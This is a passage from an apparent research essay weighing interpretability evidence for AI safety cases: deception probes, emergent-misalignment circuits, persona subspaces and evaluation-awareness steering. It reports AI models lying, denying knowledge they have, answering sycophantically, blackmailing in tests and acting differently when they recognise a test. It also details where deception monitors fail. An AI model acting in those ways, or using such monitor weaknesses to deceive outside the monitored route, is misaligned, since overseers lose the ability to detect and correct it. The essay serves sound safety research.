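2. The same subspace controls deception in deployment.
3. Monitoring or editing that subspace therefore covers deception in deployment.

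The second step is the shared-mechanism claim, with deployment in place of task B. Experiments can establish the first step directly, but deployment includes tasks that nobody has tested, so the second step relies on the theory that deception is a single mechanism inside the model, wherever it occurs. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), when a step relies on an outside theory, the safety case must show that the theory is appropriate and that the developer has applied it soundly.

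The third step combines monitoring and editing, which need different evidence. A monitor works if the model's states differ along the subspace when it deceives, whereas an edit works only if changing the state there changes the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that identify a concept well, although steering towards the concept makes the model express it less. A developer who found such a direction for deception could use it to build a working monitor, but subtracting it would make the model more deceptive.

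### Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie

Most research on monitoring uses linear probes, and many of these probes transfer very well from one subject to another. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the kind of fact used in training explained only 2.5% of the variance in probe performance. Transfer to a new subject is therefore an easier test than transfer to a new kind of lie.

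Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) changed both in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two new sets of lies. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

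In one set, the model lied sycophantically, changing its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. Because labeling a true statement a lie is debatable, the failure on sycophancy is more serious.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so Ying and colleagues rightly conclude that poor transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists. But this doesn't help a safety argument much, because finding the direction required examples of every kind of lie. Steering along the general direction also slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth increased it. The direction that detects the most kinds of lie may therefore not be one that the model uses.

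Whether a probe "generalises" can depend on the threshold a study chooses. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so 0.55 on sycophancy would pass. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) is too strict in the other direction, describing probes with a cosine below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine below 0.05, so a cosine of 0.4 would be strong evidence of something in common. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the states vary explained 98%.

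In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used much better nulls. They subtracted a model's average state when playing honest characters from its average state when playing deceptive ones, and used the resulting "persona direction" to detect lies in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by four open models. In one of its datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it did.

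Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the model, separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. The researchers therefore also ran the test on only the replies that read "I do not know the answer." word for word, which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. On these, every persona direction at Llama's middle layer scored within the range of 1,000 random directions.

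The researchers also built a direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, writing the same denial after each. This knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. The researchers had also added deceptive and honest characters to an earlier set of personas. A third null added random characters instead, and the gain from the deceptive and honest characters was no larger than the gain from the random ones.

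### Emergent misalignment across fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. If every such fine-tune used the same mechanism, a developer could monitor or remove it without knowing which data had caused the problem.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) studied three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each one, it ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's state along a misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If five heads were picked at random for each fine-tune, all three sets would have a head in common less than once in a thousand draws.

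They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Fine-tuned on bad advice about | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads (mean of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

None of the random sets, matched layer by layer to the selected heads, did as well. But ten draws can't give a p-value below 0.09 for any one model, and all the answers came from nine prompts. In the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained.

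The best evidence of a shared function comes from swapping the three common heads' outputs between models. The swapped outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a fine-tune on good medical advice had almost no effect on that preference. But the three harmful fine-tunes are much less than three independent tests, because they all started from the same model and the researchers compared them on responses that the medical one had written.

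In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response with two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference between the model's states gave a rank-four subspace for each of four domains. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times the overlap between random subspaces.

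That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped by 0.801, over 1,000 times the random level. Even the persona and style subspaces, which Nadaf argues are distinct, overlap more than 100 times as much as random ones. As with attention heads, comparison with unrelated properties is a much stricter test than comparison with chance, and Nadaf reports both.

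The intervention is more convincing. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's states throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace may be necessary for learning from such data at all, not just for generalising from it.

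Nadaf also edited the weights in three ways after fine-tuning, and the tendency towards misalignment remained each time. In one case, about 97% of the structure formed again inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. So the third step of the argument can fail even when the subspace is the right one.

### Interpretability in published safety documents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk assessments that set out their reasoning as numbered claims. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The four supporting claims concern experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. None of these headings refers to a single internal mechanism. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition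 that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic's response to that problem has relied partly on interpretability. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the Indian online brokerage and news publisher Upstox, Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness was not hiding important alignment issues, based on improved tests, interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments.

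One way Anthropic tests a model is by steering it away from evaluation awareness and checking whether it behaves worse. According to Hua, who works on similar experiments, doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. Using such a result to predict behavior in deployment assumes that the steered model resembles one that really believes it is deployed, which is another claim about a shared mechanism.

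A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open model, and added an unusual null, a steering vector for whether books are on the top or bottom shelf. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, that this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation-awareness vector did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often mentioned that it was in a test. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes of behaviour under evaluation, but a change after steering can't show this without a comparison with an unrelated vector.

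Anthropic has also measured evaluation awareness without steering. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. A safety argument needs that estimate, because the influence could be anything from slightly more careful wording to withholding a harmful action only during tests.

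### From a transfer score to a detection rate

In the mental-space experiments, Qwen's average cross-task flip rate was 0.83. If the behaviour were deception, an edit with the same rate would fail to control it in 17 of every 100 cases. The chance of at least one failure in ten independent cases would be 84%. If the failures were concentrated in one kind of input, the edit might never work on that kind.

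A flip rate, even a perfect one, also doesn't measure how well a monitor could detect deception by reading the subspace. In a swap, the researcher sets the subspace to a chosen value, whereas a monitor has to read values that the model produces itself, and those may overlap for honest and deceptive answers.

An AUROC doesn't give the detection rate at a particular threshold, because it averages over all thresholds. If the scores of lies and honest answers form two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 catches only about 37% of lies when it flags 1% of honest answers. On the dataset of denied knowledge, one standard probe at the middle layer mostly ranked Llama's lies above its honest answers, but it flagged none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

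Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds separately for each dataset, so that 1% of its honest answers were flagged. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Suppose a monitor with these rates reads 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 47 and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 22 is real. That may be good enough if a second check takes little effort, but it would not justify blocking every flagged response. None of these numbers can be calculated from a transfer index.

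### Counting tasks

A claim about new tasks needs a sample of tasks, however many items each task contains. The bound for untested models applies here too. If a mechanism works on all of n independently drawn tasks, it could still fail, at 95% confidence, on up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of new ones:

| Tasks tested, with no failures | Failure rate on new tasks could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
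| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Most of the studies described here have between two and ten tasks. If Ying and colleagues had stopped after their five kinds of truth, they would have reported good transfer everywhere. The two sets of lies they added both produced failures, which is not surprising, since five successes only bound the failure rate at 45%.

Researchers must also decide in advance what counts as failure on a task. Under a lenient definition, such as counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, a record with no failures is easy to get and nearly worthless as evidence.

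### Why deployment isn't a larger sample of the same tasks

The bound assumes that the new tasks come from the same pool as the tested ones. Deployment breaks this assumption in several ways, so the true failure rate could be well above the figures in the table.

Researchers choose tasks with answers they can score. To test a lie detector, they must already know which answers are lies, so test sets leave out the lies that people find hardest to recognise. Many test tasks are also short, while a deployed model may work for hours with tools and other people's files.

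Transfer can also depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred only weakly to factual questions, but its score rose to 0.96 when the prompts told the model to assess whether statements were true. Transfer still failed on harder tasks. A developer can't assume that users will phrase their requests like the test prompts.

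The deployed model may also differ from the tested one. Ying and colleagues compared the chat model Llama-3.3-70B with its base model. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model but 0.62 in the chat model. If the developer trains the model further after the transfer test, the result may no longer hold.

A model that detects a test may behave differently during it. This is a particular problem for deception, because the test may suppress the behaviour that the developer most needs to observe.

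Sampling real conversations at random would reduce the first two problems. The developer could sort them by kind of task, build test cases from each kind, and count each kind once. The bound would then apply to that traffic and that version of the model. It still wouldn't cover new uses or deception so rare that the sample contained no examples.

### Matching the evidence to its use

How much evidence is enough depends on what the developer will do with the claim:

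| Use | Consequence if the claim is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A wasted follow-up experiment | Transfer above a random-subspace floor on one other task |
| Supporting one monitor among several | Missed cases and false alarms | Detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, on kinds of deception absent from training; a comparison with a detector that reads only the text |
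| Supporting an edit | Harmful behaviour continues or returns | Ablation on both tasks; matched random edits; tests of other abilities and of whether the behaviour comes back |
| Carrying a claim that a behaviour is absent | The developer deploys a dangerous model | All of the above in the deployed model, with trained nulls; a large sample of realistic tasks; evidence that no other route produces the behaviour |

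The last requirement, that every route to deception passes through the monitored subspace, is the hardest to meet. A successful transfer test shows that the subspace can control deception on certain inputs, but it doesn't test whether the model has another way to deceive. If the monitor detects nothing, that shows only that the model isn't deceiving through this subspace.

By this standard, the knowledge direction is useful for suggesting hypotheses, and might support a monitor on the two models where it clearly worked. The attention heads Haseeb and Tahir identified are good candidates for further tests. No study discussed here comes close to supporting a claim of absence.

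### How strict the standard should be

There is a good argument for strictness when a claim could lead to deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developer. The reviewers built three counter-cases and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify the strong form of this claim. They also note that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the bound above, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion independent tests without a failure.

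The limits of behavioural testing are also an argument for interpretability. If no feasible number of tests can show that a behaviour is absent, understanding the mechanism may be the only way to support that claim. Rejecting all imperfect internal evidence would leave developers with only behavioural tests, which the reviewers also criticise.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a more lenient view. It argues that evaluating a model's internals is probably feasible today because current methods, though imperfect, can help evaluators form hypotheses about how a model will behave and decide what to investigate next.

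Discarding partial evidence can greatly weaken a safety argument. The knowledge direction failed on one of four models, so it would not pass a strict test of generality. But it worked on lies that Liars' Bench found a language model judge couldn't detect by reading the transcript, even though that judge was the best detector overall. Suppose the judge catches 60% of all lies and an internal monitor catches 30% of those the judge misses. Together they catch 72%. If the monitor catches only lies that the judge already catches, the total stays at 60%. The useful measurement is therefore how well the monitor detects lies that the other detectors miss, and it can do this well without being general.

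Strict standards make sense for claims of absence, but applying them to every monitor and hypothesis would be a mistake. A weak monitor does little harm when added to other safeguards. It becomes dangerous if a developer relaxes those safeguards because the monitor has flagged nothing, since the developer is then using it as evidence of absence.
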